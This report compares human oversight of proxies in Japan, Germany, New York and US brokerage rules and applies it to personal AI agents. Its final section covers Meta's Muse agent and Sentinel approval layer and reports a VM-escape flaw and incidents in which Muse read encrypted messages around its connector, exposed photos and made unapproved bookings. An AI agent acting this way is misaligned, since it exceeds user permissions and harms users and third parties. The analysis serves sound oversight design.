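People in Japan signed about 19,000 voluntary guardianship contracts in 2025, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research's *Is Preparation for Cognitive Decline Sufficient?* (2026). The family courts received 881 requests to appoint a supervisor in 2025 and granted 731, as the Supreme Court's *Overview of Adult Guardianship Cases* (2026) records. Only 2,833 voluntary guardianships were in force at the end of that December, up from 2,663 four years earlier.

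That is one appointment for every 26 contracts signed. The ratio overstates the problem, because people sign years before they expect to need a guardian, and some die without ever needing one. It may be fairer to compare the 2025 appointments with the roughly 10,000 contracts signed in 2015, since those signers have had ten years in which to need a guardian. The appointments still come to only about 7% of that number.

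The justice ministry's survey helps separate harmless delay from avoidance. In late 2021 and late 2022 the ministry wrote to about 180,000 people, both principals and future guardians, whose contracts had gone at least three and a half years without a supervisor. About 85% of those who replied had not applied for one, and about 68% gave the good reason that the principal was still capable. But when the ministry asked those who had not applied what they would do if the principal's judgement declined, only 47% said they would certainly or probably apply. Another 31% said they would not, probably would not, or did not know.

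Of that 31%, almost half saw no problem with continuing under an ordinary contract of agency. About a quarter found the court application a burden, a similar share disliked the idea of supervision, 23% objected to paying the supervisor, and 22% were uneasy about not knowing who the supervisor would be. The response rate was only 14%, and guardians with something to hide were presumably less likely to reply, so the true share who would not apply may be higher.

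Ignorance explains some of the rest. Among relatives who had agreed to serve as guardian, 32% did not know that anyone had to apply for a supervisor. Yet 63% of respondents said they signed partly because the contract came with an official system to protect the principal. That system starts only when someone applies for a supervisor, and in many cases it would have depended on a relative who did not know this.

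Ordinary agency contracts make the omission easy. A discussion paper for Japan's Legislative Council, which advises the justice minister on law reform, describes a common arrangement in which the principal signs two contracts at once. The first lets the future guardian manage her affairs immediately, without a supervisor. The second is supposed to take over when her capacity declines, with a supervisor in place. In a ministry survey of notaries, 1,488 of the 2,549 contracts drawn up in May and June 2025 were of this kind. Under such an arrangement, Anna can already use Ruth's bank account when Ruth becomes ill. Applying to the court would give Anna little new power, but she would then have a supervisor and Ruth would have to pay a monthly fee.

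An AI agent with standing permissions would likewise already have access when its user lost capacity. If oversight began only when a relative filled in a form, many users would probably never get an overseer.

### The 2026 reform

Japan's parliament has now relaxed the rule as part of a wider reform of guardianship law, which it passed on 17 June 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill Overhauling Guardianship System*. The government promulgated the reform a week later as Act No. 45. The guardianship provisions must take effect within two and a half years of promulgation, by late December 2028. They will also govern contracts signed earlier, according to the justice ministry's summary of the reform (2026).

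The main change lets a family court start a guardianship without a supervisor, and oversee the guardian directly, if a supervisor is clearly unnecessary. Advocates of direct oversight argued that it would save the principal the supervisor's fee. According to a later Legislative Council paper, they also argued that family courts already oversee lawyers and other professionals in statutory guardianship, so overseeing them in voluntary cases would be much the same work.

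The exception may do little to help the families who complain about supervision. When members of parliament asked when a supervisor would be clearly unnecessary, the government gave the example of a guardian who was a lawyer or similar professional with expertise in guardianship, had already done work for the principal and had no business dealings with her. Anna, a daughter serving without pay, would not meet that description. About 64% of the future guardians in the ministry's survey were relatives. Direct oversight also moves work to the courts, and the upper house's legal affairs committee asked the government and the Supreme Court to provide enough judges and staff.

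To address the missing application, another change will let the principal name, in a notarial deed, anyone she likes as someone who can ask the court to start the guardianship. The ministry suggests someone who knows how she is living, even if not a relative. Ruth could name her friend Helen, who sees her every week and has no reason to avoid a supervisor. Helen would have no duty to apply, but the decision would no longer rest only with Anna and the family.

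The reform also makes contracts easier to change. At present, once a guardianship has begun, the parties cannot change its terms and can only cancel the whole contract, with the court's permission. Daiwa expected the new law to allow changes and to let the court approve a partial cancellation. A voluntary guardian will also be able to serve alongside a court-appointed assistant who holds only the powers that the contract lacks. An AI agent's user would want the same flexibility, since spending limits that suit Ruth at seventy-four may not cover a care home's fees at eighty.

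It is unclear how much these changes will raise the number of active guardianships. Daiwa thought they would help but did not estimate by how much. It also noted that only about three in ten people in a 2019 government survey had heard of voluntary guardianship.

### Germany's supervising guardian

In Germany, a person who holds a power of attorney can start using it without going to court. Anna could act for Ruth as soon as Ruth had signed the document and handed it over, and could continue after Ruth became ill, with nobody checking her work. A court intervenes only under section 1820 of the German Civil Code, in force since January 2023, which provides for a *Kontrollbetreuer*, or supervising guardian.

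The court must find that illness or disability prevents Ruth from exercising her rights against Anna, and that there are concrete indications that Anna is not managing Ruth's affairs as they agreed or as Ruth wishes, or would wish if she could say. Unpaid nursing-home bills or transfers from Ruth's savings to Anna's account might be enough, but a general feeling that a large estate needs watching is not. Anyone can alert the court, which then makes its own enquiries. The court may not appoint a guardian against Ruth's free will.

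Once appointed, the supervising guardian takes over the rights Ruth can no longer use. He can ask Anna for information and accounts, and claim money back from her. The court may also authorise him to demand information from third parties such as a bank. Anna keeps her power of attorney and continues to pay the bills. Ruth pays a professional supervising guardian if she can afford to; otherwise, public funds cover the fee.

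If this is too slow, the court can suspend the power by forbidding Anna to use it and ordering her to hand the document to the guardian. It may do this if there is an urgent danger that Anna will act against Ruth's wishes and so seriously endanger Ruth or her property, or if Anna obstructs the guardian. The document matters because, under German law, a bank that has seen the original may generally go on trusting it until Anna gives it back. When the danger has passed, the court must lift the suspension and have the document returned to her, unless the power itself has ended.

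Revocation is harder. For a power that covers personal care or important parts of Ruth's finances, the guardian may revoke only if keeping the power would make serious harm sufficiently likely and no milder measure seems able to prevent it. The court must also approve. Revocation is usually irreversible, because a principal who has lost capacity cannot sign a new power. A court-appointed guardian would then have to act for Ruth in place of Anna, whom Ruth had chosen.

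An agent's overseer could follow the same order of steps. She would read the records after a warning, suspend the agent if money was at risk, and replace it only if suspension and narrower permissions would not be enough. Unlike a simple off switch, the German court's suspension ends when the reasons for it end. The same rule would prevent an overseer from leaving Ruth's bills unpaid indefinitely after a false alarm.

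### New York's monitor

In New York, oversight depends on whether Ruth, the principal, chooses it when she signs. The state's standard form for a power of attorney has an optional section where she can name one or more monitors. Under section 5-1509 of the General Obligations Law, a monitor can ask the attorney for a record of everything he has received, spent and done on Ruth's behalf, and can seek to compel him to provide it. The attorney has fifteen days to answer a written request.

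The standard form also directs third parties with records of the transactions to give them to the monitor on request. This may be the monitor's most useful right, because if Anna hid a payment, she would probably also leave it out of her own record, but the bank's statement would still show it. A monitor for an AI agent would need the same access to outside records.

If Anna ignores the request, the monitor can sue under section 5-1510 to make her produce the record. The monitor can also ask the court to remove Anna for breaching her duties or for being unfit, unable or unwilling to perform them. The monitor cannot veto Anna's decisions or suspend the power herself, so Anna can continue to spend while the case proceeds. Ruth's husband, children or parents can also bring a removal case, so the monitor's advantage over them is her right to see the records first.

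The statute gives the monitor authority but does not set out a duty to use it. A friend who agrees to be named might never ask for a statement, and Ruth might believe for years that somebody was watching. If a court followed the trial judge in the McLean case, it might also find that the friend was not at fault because the friend knew too little.

### Standing, triggered and optional oversight compared

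A supervisor in Japan costs money every month, even if the guardian is honest. In Germany, supervision costs nothing until a court has evidence of trouble. A New York monitor who is a friend may cost nothing until she needs a lawyer.

Whether the standing fee is worth paying depends mainly on how much money the agent can reach. An overseer who charges $100 a month costs $1,200 a year. If Ruth's agent can draw only on a $6,000 household account, the overseer would need a 20% chance each year of preventing its complete loss to cover her fee. If the agent can draw on $200,000 in savings, a 0.6% chance would be enough. This calculation leaves out non-financial harm, such as an email that ends a friendship. Still, it suggests that a user should first limit what the agent can reach, and pay for regular supervision only if the agent must have access to large sums.

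Take-up is harder to compare. Japan's figures show that requiring a supervisor can result in very little supervision if families can avoid the step that triggers the appointment. In statutory guardianship, where a supervisor is optional, Japanese courts appointed one at the outset in only 1,375 of the 39,860 cases they approved in 2025 (3.4%), according to the Supreme Court. That does not prove that standing supervisors are useless, because about 84% of the guardians in those cases came from outside the family, most of them professionals, and the courts oversee them anyway. New York has no general register of powers of attorney, so nobody knows how many name a monitor. A German count would be a poor measure of take-up, because courts there appoint a supervising guardian only after finding grounds for concern.

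The chance of catching abuse probably depends on its form. If Anna took $300 a month and recorded it as groceries, a standing supervisor who compared receipts with bank statements might notice within a year. Germany's court would hear of it only if someone such as a brother or a neighbour became suspicious, which rarely happens over groceries. New York's monitor would find it by requesting the records and reading them carefully. But if Anna moved $40,000 in one afternoon, all three overseers would typically learn of it afterwards. Only a limit on the account or a veto over large transfers would have stopped her.

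The case for standing oversight is stronger with an AI agent. An agent can make more transactions in a night than Anna makes in a month, so a delay of fifteen days does far more harm. It also keeps its records in a form that software can check as they appear, which should make continuous reading cheaper than a lawyer's monthly fee. A triggered system also works less well with agents. Germany relies on relatives, carers and bank staff to notice that something is wrong with a person they know, but an agent's messages go out under Ruth's name and may look as if she wrote them.

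Little of this reasoning rests on measured results. No published study seems to compare losses under supervised and unsupervised powers of attorney in these three places. Japan's Supreme Court counts misconduct by guardians. Its latest tally lists 26 cases involving professionals that courts finished dealing with in 2025, with losses of about 160 million yen (about $1.1 million at 150 yen to the dollar). But the tally combines different kinds of guardian and includes only discovered misconduct, so a system with better supervisors might report more abuse.

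A useful study would follow similar principals with and without a supervisor, and record how much they lost, how long each loss went unnoticed and how much they recovered. It would also have to account for why some principals have a supervisor and others don't. German courts appoint one where they already suspect a problem, so supervised attorneys there would look worse than unsupervised ones even if supervision worked well. New Yorkers who name a monitor may be more careful than those who don't. Japan's reform will create a group of guardians whom courts oversee directly, but courts will put the safest cases in that group. Providers of personal agents could run a fairer test by offering an overseer to a randomly chosen half of the users who ask for one and comparing the two groups' disputed payments a year later.

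### Oversight after the user loses capacity

All three designs depend on someone recognising that the principal can no longer look after herself. A doctor can assess her, but only if someone asks for an assessment. The user of an AI agent should give the job of noticing the decline and calling the doctor to someone other than the relative who runs the agent for her or expects to inherit from her.

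She could also make the agent's authority expire unless she confirmed its permissions, perhaps every ninety days. If Ruth did not respond, the agent would keep paying established bills, stop everything else and notify Helen. This would work well if Ruth had a stroke but badly if she developed dementia, since she might still confirm every time. Helen would still need to visit, and she could decide when to go by checking the agent's record for changes, such as five orders for the same kettle.

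A user who loses capacity should keep at least part of her right to switch the agent off. Japan requires a court's permission to cancel an active guardianship, which protects a confused principal from dismissing the daughter who pays for her care. Pausing an agent is less drastic, so the agreement could let Ruth do it at any time, provided that the agent kept paying for her rent, insurance and care. Helen's consent would be required before it resumed other work or gained new permissions. A fraudster who telephoned Ruth could then persuade her to pause the agent, but she could not give it access to her savings without Helen's consent.

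Helen would also need some power to change the agent's instructions, because Ruth could no longer do so and her needs would change. Helen could narrow a permission on her own, since a mistake there would usually cause only inconvenience. She should need the agreement of a second person, whom Ruth had named while well, to widen a permission, for example to let the agent pay a care home $6,000 a month.

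## Relatives and friends as trusted contacts

A trusted contact is a relative or friend whom a company may tell when a customer seems to be in trouble. The contact cannot move money, access the account or give the company orders, and so has much less power than New York's monitor, who can demand an attorney's records and ask a court to remove the attorney. American brokers have asked customers to name a trusted contact since 2018, and OpenAI added a version to ChatGPT in May 2026. Neither scheme covers personal agents, but both are existing examples of overseers with no removal, veto or amendment power.

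### How a broker uses a trusted contact

FINRA, a not-for-profit body that regulates American brokerage firms under the SEC's oversight, sets the terms in two rules. One of them, *4512. Customer Account Information*, requires a firm to make reasonable efforts to obtain the name and details of an adult it may contact about the account. If Ruth names nobody, the firm can still open her account. The firm must tell her in writing what it may discuss with her contact. It may disclose information about the account to deal with possible financial exploitation, and it may check with the contact Ruth's address, her health or who holds her power of attorney. FINRA (2019) confirmed that the firm need not suspect exploitation first, so it can ring her friend Helen just because Ruth's post keeps coming back.

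The firm, rather than the trusted contact, has the power to stop a transaction. FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* applies to customers aged 65 or over, and to younger adults whom the firm reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. Suppose a caller persuades Ruth, who is 74, to withdraw $40,000. If the firm reasonably believes that somebody is exploiting her, an authorised employee in a supervisory, compliance or legal role can put the withdrawal on hold. The firm must begin an internal review immediately and, within two business days, tell both Ruth and her trusted contact, Helen, about the hold and the reason for it. It doesn't have to tell anyone who is unavailable or whom it reasonably suspects of taking part in the exploitation.

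The hold lasts up to 15 business days. The firm can add 10 more if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state regulator, another agency with jurisdiction or a court. The hold can therefore last 55 business days, or eleven weeks, unless an agency or court ends or extends it. Helen can tell the firm that Ruth met the caller online a month ago, but she can't release the money or keep it frozen.

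Rule 2165 doesn't require the firm to delay a withdrawal either. It is a safe harbour, so a firm that delays a customer's money does not breach three other FINRA rules if it follows the procedure.

A provider that copied this scheme should likewise freeze the money before telling the contact. An agent can act at three in the morning, and an alert alone would have no effect until Helen woke up and reached Ruth. But a three-week hold would be too long for most of an agent's transactions. A day or two may be enough for Helen to ask Ruth about a payment to an unfamiliar account.

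### Longer holds and a "speed bump"

Neither rule has changed since 2022, but FINRA wants to extend both. Its *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) set out the changes in January, and FINRA (2026) announced in August that it had filed a revised version with the SEC.

The maximum hold under Rule 2165 would rise to 145 business days, or 29 weeks. Firms had complained that adult protective services agencies, which investigate abuse, often had not finished by day 55. The agencies' national association told FINRA that an investigation of financial exploitation can take more than a year. A firm could extend a hold past day 55 only if it kept asking the agency about the case, had received no response and still reasonably believed that someone was exploiting the customer.

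A new Rule 2166 would let a firm delay a transaction for any adult customer if it reasonably believed someone was defrauding her. FINRA calls this a "speed bump", meant to give the firm time to talk to the customer away from the fraudster. The August version allows a delay of ten business days, up from five in the January draft. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) reports that firms and advocacy groups had pushed for more time. As of 30 November, FINRA's *Notices* included no announcement that these changes had taken effect, so the 55-day limit still seems to apply.

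A less prominent proposal would confirm in the rule's text that a firm may restrict a whole account, as long as it still allows legitimate payments such as regular bills. Similarly, a paused agent could keep paying Ruth's rent.

Commenters disagreed about the January draft. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, objected to requiring firms to notify the trusted contact of suspected fraud when the customer shows no sign of vulnerability, and wanted to let firms decide. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, supported some of the changes but wanted FINRA to go further. NASAA (2026), which represents state securities regulators, asked for clearer rules on how firms use and verify trusted contacts.

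Privacy is a good argument for SIFMA's position, since a healthy woman of forty may not want her brother to learn that she nearly fell for a romance scam. But when an agent's user names her contact, she could decide, instead of the firm, which events that person will hear about.

### How many people name a contact

In a 2024 survey by FINRA's foundation, 42% of investors said they had named a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021, and 53% said they had not. Of those without a contact, 49% were willing to name one and 81% did not recall being asked, although firms had been required to make reasonable efforts to obtain one for six years. Some investors had probably forgotten, and firms could wait to ask holders of older accounts until they next updated the records. If everyone who was willing had named a contact, the share would have been about 68%.

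FINRA hopes to increase the use of trusted contacts by letting firms call them "emergency contacts", a more familiar term, and by letting a customer choose one person for all her accounts at a firm. Some customers had named a contact for one account and overlooked the others.

Take-up already looks much better than for Japan's compulsory supervisors. Naming a contact costs nothing and involves no court. But the survey figure may overstate how many people have a useful contact. Rule 4512 does not require the firm to check that Helen has agreed to the role or even knows about it. The telephone number on file for her may also be ten years old, although firms must make reasonable efforts to update the details when they periodically review certain customer records.

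For agents, the best time to ask for a trusted contact is probably when the user connects her bank account, because she is already thinking about what could go wrong. A question in the settings menu would mostly reach people who look for it.

### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name one other adult as a trusted contact in the settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and must accept it within a week for the feature to turn on. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can also leave.

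Automated systems flag conversations in which the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern. ChatGPT then tells the user that OpenAI may notify her contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact herself. A small team of trained staff reviews the case, and OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message by email, by text or in the app. The message gives the general reason for the alert and encourages the contact to check in with the user, but includes no details or transcript of the conversation.

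The feature is available only for personal accounts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*. It extends to adults a safety alert that OpenAI had built for parents of teenagers. OpenAI introduced its protections for minors in September 2025, after the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature covers self-harm, but not financial trouble or an agent's mistakes. If one of the company's dots paid the same bill five times overnight, the feature would not alert the user's contact.

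Some of the design would work for agents. Contacts who have accepted an invitation at least know that they have the job. Telling the user before the contact gives the user a chance to explain a false alarm, although it would also alert a dishonest relative who was using the user's account.

OpenAI's human review would be harder to copy for agents. Its staff assess what a user has written about herself, whereas an agent provider's staff would sometimes have to decide whether to tell a customer's daughter that their own company's product had made a mistake. A broker faces that conflict of interest less often, because the person it suspects is usually an outsider. The user could avoid the problem by choosing automatic alerts, for example whenever the agent pays a new account.

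### The case for relatives and the case against

Someone close to the user can judge things that an outsider cannot. A $900 payment from Ruth to a church choir might look odd to a professional, but Helen, who is close to her, knows that Ruth has sung in the choir for thirty years. Helen also sees Ruth every week and, unlike a professional supervisor, doesn't charge.

The same closeness creates conflicts. A son who expects to inherit may treat every holiday his mother books as the agent's mistake. If he lives on her money, he is unlikely to report the agent's payments to him. An abusive husband could learn from an alert that his wife had paid a lawyer or booked a hotel room.

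Professional rules prevent some of these conflicts by barring certain people from the role. FINRA's *Trusted Contact Persons* describes a rule that generally requires brokers to decline if a customer wants to name them as beneficiary, executor or trustee. Japan likewise bars a guardian's closest relatives from supervising the guardian. But barring heirs from the role could leave Ruth with nobody in the family to ask.

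American evidence on theft by relatives comes largely from suspicious activity reports, which banks and other financial firms file with the federal government when they suspect a crime. Since 2013 the electronic form has had a category for elder financial exploitation, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB publishes report on elder abuse based on newly available SARs data* (2019). The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used that category to find cases for its *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2019) and drew a random sample of 1,051 reports from April 2013 to September 2017.

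AARP, the American association for older people, reported that strangers were responsible in 51% of cases and people the victim knew, such as relatives or fiduciaries, in 36%. The remaining reports did not specify. When the victim knew the suspect, the average loss was about $50,000, according to RegReport's *Hundreds of thousands of suspicious activity reports involve older customers* (2019). That was higher than the average for any age group in the study.

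Newer figures come from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports. It examined filings from June 2022 to June 2023 that were marked as elder exploitation or contained a key term from its 2022 advisory. NASCUS's *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2024) reports 155,415 such filings, involving roughly $27 billion in suspicious activity, which is not a measure of victims' losses. FinCEN classed about 80% of the reports it analysed as scams by strangers or impostors and about 20% as theft by someone the victim trusted, most often an adult child.

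Strangers' share seems to have risen sharply, but the two studies are hard to compare. The advisory may have prompted firms to report more scams. The CFPB's *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2021) counted 62,014 reports in 2020, well under half of FinCEN's later total. The mix also depends on who files. In slides about the earlier sample, CFPB (2019) showed that 69% of reports from money-transfer and similar businesses described scams, compared with 27% from banks and credit unions. Scams have probably grown as well. Americans over 60 reported more than $7.7 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, up from $4.8 billion in 2024.

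Both studies count suspected cases, and some crimes are less likely to raise suspicion than others. A bank clerk may question a pensioner's wire transfer to a stranger abroad, but a daughter who steals with her mother's debit card can appear to be shopping for her. The CFPB's slides list debit-card withdrawals as a common pattern in exploitation by relatives and fiduciaries. Theft by relatives is therefore probably more underreported than scams.

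The figures do not show how likely any particular relative is to steal. If the 20% share held for all 155,415 filings, about 31,000 reports in a year would have concerned a trusted person, in a country with tens of millions of people over 65. Even if banks missed nine cases in ten, most relatives would be honest. Still, Ruth cannot be sure that her own relatives are, and she may find it hardest to judge at the time she most needs their help.

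The best argument for giving relatives only the right to receive notices is that it limits what a dishonest relative can do. A nephew who can add payees to Ruth's agent can rob her. If he only receives alerts, he cannot redirect a payment, though he could still use what he learns to put pressure on her. Ruth could reduce the remaining risk by naming two contacts, say her daughter and Helen, and having any alert about a payment to one of them go to the other.

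Such a role also has clear limits. Helen can ring Ruth, visit her, warn the bank or report her concerns to adult protective services. If Ruth has fallen for the caller's story and tells Helen to mind her own business, Helen's only remaining option is to try to persuade her.

### What the contact has to see

A trustee manages one pool of money, but a personal agent may read its user's entire inbox, and an overseer who wanted to judge everything the agent did would have to read the inbox too. The SEC has accepted that brokers may disclose account information to trusted contacts under its privacy rule, Regulation S-P, because the customer has consented or because the disclosure protects her from fraud. Ruth could consent to similar disclosures about her agent, but her sister, whose letters are also in the inbox, has not consented.

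No published study seems to compare different levels of access for an agent's overseer, so the choice has to be based on what the overseer would see and miss at each level.

With full access, Helen could see every message, payment and instruction. She could notice that the agent had declined a hospital appointment in Ruth's name because it clashed with a delivery, which would not appear in payment records. She would also learn Ruth's diagnosis, her quarrels and perhaps the contents of her will. If Helen's account were insecure, an intruder could read all of it. And she might stop looking after a month, since few friends would want to keep reading someone else's email. Full access therefore makes most sense for a short investigation after something has gone wrong.

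A weekly summary reveals less. It might show that the agent made fourteen payments totalling $1,130, two of them to new payees, and sent thirty-one emails. Helen could spot a sudden rise in spending without learning what Ruth bought. She would probably miss the hospital appointment and any payment the agent had mislabelled. The payment totals should come from the bank, and a program other than the agent could count the emails.

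Alerts are the most private option, but false alarms can easily make them useless. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a month, one of which is harmful, and the alert system wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Helen would receive about twenty false alarms and at most one real warning. By the third month she might be deleting the alerts unread. A few narrow triggers would work better, such as a new payee, a change to a spending limit or a payment several times larger than usual.

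How much an alert must contain depends on what Helen can do about it. ChatGPT's notice can leave out the conversation because the contact only has to get in touch with the user. If Helen's only task is to ring Ruth, "your friend's agent is about to pay a new account" may be enough. If she could veto the payment, she would also need its details.

Ruth could start by having Helen receive alerts, and let her open the records behind a particular alert when she has a reason to. For an alert about the roofer, Helen could open only the roofer's invoices and the matching bank entries. The system could notify Ruth each time Helen opened a record, so that Ruth could object if her friend became too curious. Once Ruth could no longer object, someone else would have to receive those notices.

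## Meta's Muse and the Sentinel that approves its actions

Unlike a trusted contact, who can only warn, Meta's Sentinel can stop what Muse is about to do. Its veto resembles Helen's power to refuse a loan from Sam's trust, but it covers everything Muse sends to the internet. Several incidents since the September launch show what Sentinel can still fail to stop.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Ruth asks Muse to buy an atlas for Sam's birthday for less than $40. Her phone connects to a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that only she and her Muse use. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes two separate areas on this machine. Muse works in one, with a browser, Ruth's files and its own tools. Because Muse reads web pages and emails there, Meta's engineers assume that hostile instructions will sometimes get in. A program that took full control of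 Muse's area would still have no special rights over the rest of the machine, where the security programs run.

Muse's language model runs outside Ruth's machine, so Muse sends it limited data and gets back a decision about what to do next. A separate set of AI models and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as safe or suspicious) checks this traffic in both directions for prompt injection, among other things.

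Muse finds the atlas at a shop where Ruth has an account. It needs to log in, but it can't see her password. According to *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant*, a newsletter article from September, Muse works with a stand-in for the password, and another program swaps in the real one as the request leaves the machine. An attacker whose web page tricked Muse into revealing the password should therefore get only the stand-in. But the stand-in doesn't stop Muse from ordering the wrong thing once it has logged in.

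The Sentinel checks each request before it goes out. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), it looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and asks the user if it finds none. The Sentinel would normally let Muse compare atlas prices without asking Ruth. But a purchase always needs her approval, so she receives a notification showing what Muse is about to buy. If she refuses, the order should never leave the machine.

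If she approves, Muse pays through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe. Link issues a card number that works only once, so a thief who later stole it from the shop could not use it. The purchase then appears in an audit trail, which lists what Muse has done, what it plans to do and every permission Ruth has approved.

These protections depend on the virtual machine keeping Muse inside. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that, in the weeks before the launch, Meta's engineers found several flaws that could have let a Muse instance break out. A Meta source and internal documents indicated that at least one flaw could have given an ordinary Muse user access to sensitive company databases. The Sentinel runs on the same machine as Muse, so an attacker who escaped from the machine might have bypassed the Sentinel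 too.

Meta began an emergency repair effort on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch. Its engineers restricted which parts of the system Muse could reach and which network addresses the machines could contact. Koebler's source called some of the protections "half-baked" and said that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

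The source is anonymous, and Koebler notes that a security push before a big launch is not necessarily unusual. The report does not describe anyone using the flaws to steal data. Meta also pays outsiders up to $300,000 for finding a way out of the virtual machine and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. The episode gives little reason to think Muse's isolation is worse than a competitor's, but it shows that the isolation can fail.

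### Rules, a model or both

Meta's descriptions of the Sentinel differ. Meta called it a "Sentinel agent" in its launch announcement, which suggests an AI model. In its British announcement, Meta described a security agent that compares Muse's actions and outgoing information with the permissions the user has granted. A program could make that comparison without AI. If Ruth has allowed Muse to add events to her calendar until Friday, a simple rule can let Muse add an event on Thursday and stop it from adding one on Saturday.

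The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* adds that the Sentinel distinguishes reading from writing, allows low-risk tasks and asks before anything consequential. Rules can largely separate reading from writing, because services often use one kind of request to fetch data and another to change it. Risk is harder to judge, because a rule based only on the type of action would treat "See you at ten" and "The key is under the mat" alike if both were emails to the same person.

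The Sentinel most likely relies mainly on rules, perhaps with a model to help classify difficult requests. Muse as a whole certainly uses both rules and models, because the models and classifiers that Sheasha describes inspect the traffic to and from the language model before the Sentinel decides whether to approve the resulting action.

The difference between rules and models would affect a human overseer's work. If the Sentinel let a bad message through because Ruth's permission was too wide, Helen could ask her to narrow it, and the Sentinel would then block the same message every time. If a model had misjudged the message, only Meta could correct the model, and Helen could not be sure that the correction had worked. Rules also resist prompt injection better, since hidden text in an invoice cannot override a fixed list of approved payees. The text might mislead a model, particularly one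 that resembled the model that had already been misled. The Sentinel's record should therefore show whether a rule, a model or Ruth herself approved each action.

### Permissions that allow too much

When Muse handled a sale for Matt Robb, an "always allow" permission let it give out his address and arrange a pickup. The Sentinel could not help much because it checks whether a policy covers the action, and Robb had granted one. The same is true of the overnight "$1" offers if a standing permission covered them.

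Meta tells users that each approval covers only what they approved, but a program may apply an approval more broadly than the user meant. When Ruth lets Muse answer messages about her old piano, she is probably thinking of questions about its condition, but the same permission might cover a reply that tells a stranger where she lives and when she will be at home. She would be safer with a permission that let Muse answer questions but required a new approval for any message containing an address, a phone number, a price or an appointment.

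Permissions on a user's phone can expose even more, including messages from apps the user never connected to Muse. In November, Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal Meta posts about unwanted behaviour by Muse, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She had not connected Signal to Muse and did not recall being asked about it. A colleague found that Muse's default Android setup included permission to read notifications, which often contain the text of new messages.

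Reuters repeated the test with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. On an Android phone, Muse took Signal messages from the notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools. In both cases it bypassed the "Connector" tool through which users normally link an app to Muse. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

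Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, called the cases "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. Google also noted that users must deliberately allow an app to read Android notifications. Both may be right about the procedure, but the user's consent is still poorly informed. Someone who taps "allow notifications" during setup has no particular reason to expect that Muse will read her sister's encrypted messages. A clearer request would name the apps whose messages Muse could read.

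The Sentinel seems badly placed to prevent this kind of access, because it controls what leaves Muse's machine and the Signal messages came in from the user's own phone or laptop. Apple was better placed because it controls the operating system and could act without Meta's consent. In the week of the Reuters report, it restricted the use of its accessibility tools on Macs and introduced separate permissions for agents, which effectively closed the route Reuters had found. But Apple also sells products that compete with Meta's, so it may not always restrict agents solely for users' benefit.

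Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, proposed another safeguard. App developers could mark their apps as off-limits to agents in a consistent way, and operating systems would enforce the mark. That would protect Ruth's sister, who never agreed to let Muse read anything. But it might also stop Ruth from using an agent where she needs one, for example if her bank marked its app off-limits to protect its insurance sales.

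### Actions the approval step misses

Instinct made a purchase with store credit, and its approval step missed it. Store credit is worth money to the user, but a check limited to card payments would not catch its use. Such a check would also miss purchases made with loyalty points, a free trial that turns into a paid subscription, and the restaurant booking that cost Jason Yeh a $200 cancellation fee.

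An approval step could avoid this by checking whether an action commits the user to something she can't cancel for free. Under that test, the agent would need Ruth's consent to spend a gift voucher or book a table with a cancellation fee, but could reserve a library book without asking. The test is harder to program than a check for card numbers because the agent has to find the cancellation terms, and it should ask the user when it can't find them.

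Muse has had a similar failure. A Meta employee reported that it booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, although Meta says that every purchase needs the user's approval. It is unclear how the booking got through. Airbnb may already have held the employee's card details, so that the final click did not look like a payment, or the employee may have approved something without realising that it included the booking. The first would be a fault in the approval step and the second a fault in how Muse presented the request, so they would need different fixes.

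*Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant* also cites a Reuters report that Muse bypassed its guardrails in launch week and exposed a tester's personal iCloud photos. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice-president, told Reuters that errors were inevitable but that his team had built every part of the system around safety, security and privacy.

Sometimes a person takes the action instead of the agent. In September, Meta tested a "human concierge" on its own employees, according to The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, which drew on internal posts that Reuters had seen. When employees asked Muse to telephone a business, contractors quietly made some of the calls. One employee asked Muse to negotiate his internet bill, and the transcript showed that the contractor made a racist reference. Other employees worried about private information reaching call centres.

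A Meta vice-president admitted it had been "a miss" to begin the test without proper disclosure, and said the company had withdrawn the feature for now. She said Meta had wanted it because some tests suggested human callers could succeed 95% to 98% of the time, more often than the AI. A spokesperson later described employees' response as "overwhelmingly positive" and promised Meta would release the feature only with proper disclosures.

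The Sentinel could check the instruction to place such a call, but not what a contractor said or wrote down afterwards. If a provider uses human helpers, the user's record should show which actions they took. Otherwise, an overseer could narrow the agent's permissions to correct something a person did.

### When the agent's account is wrong

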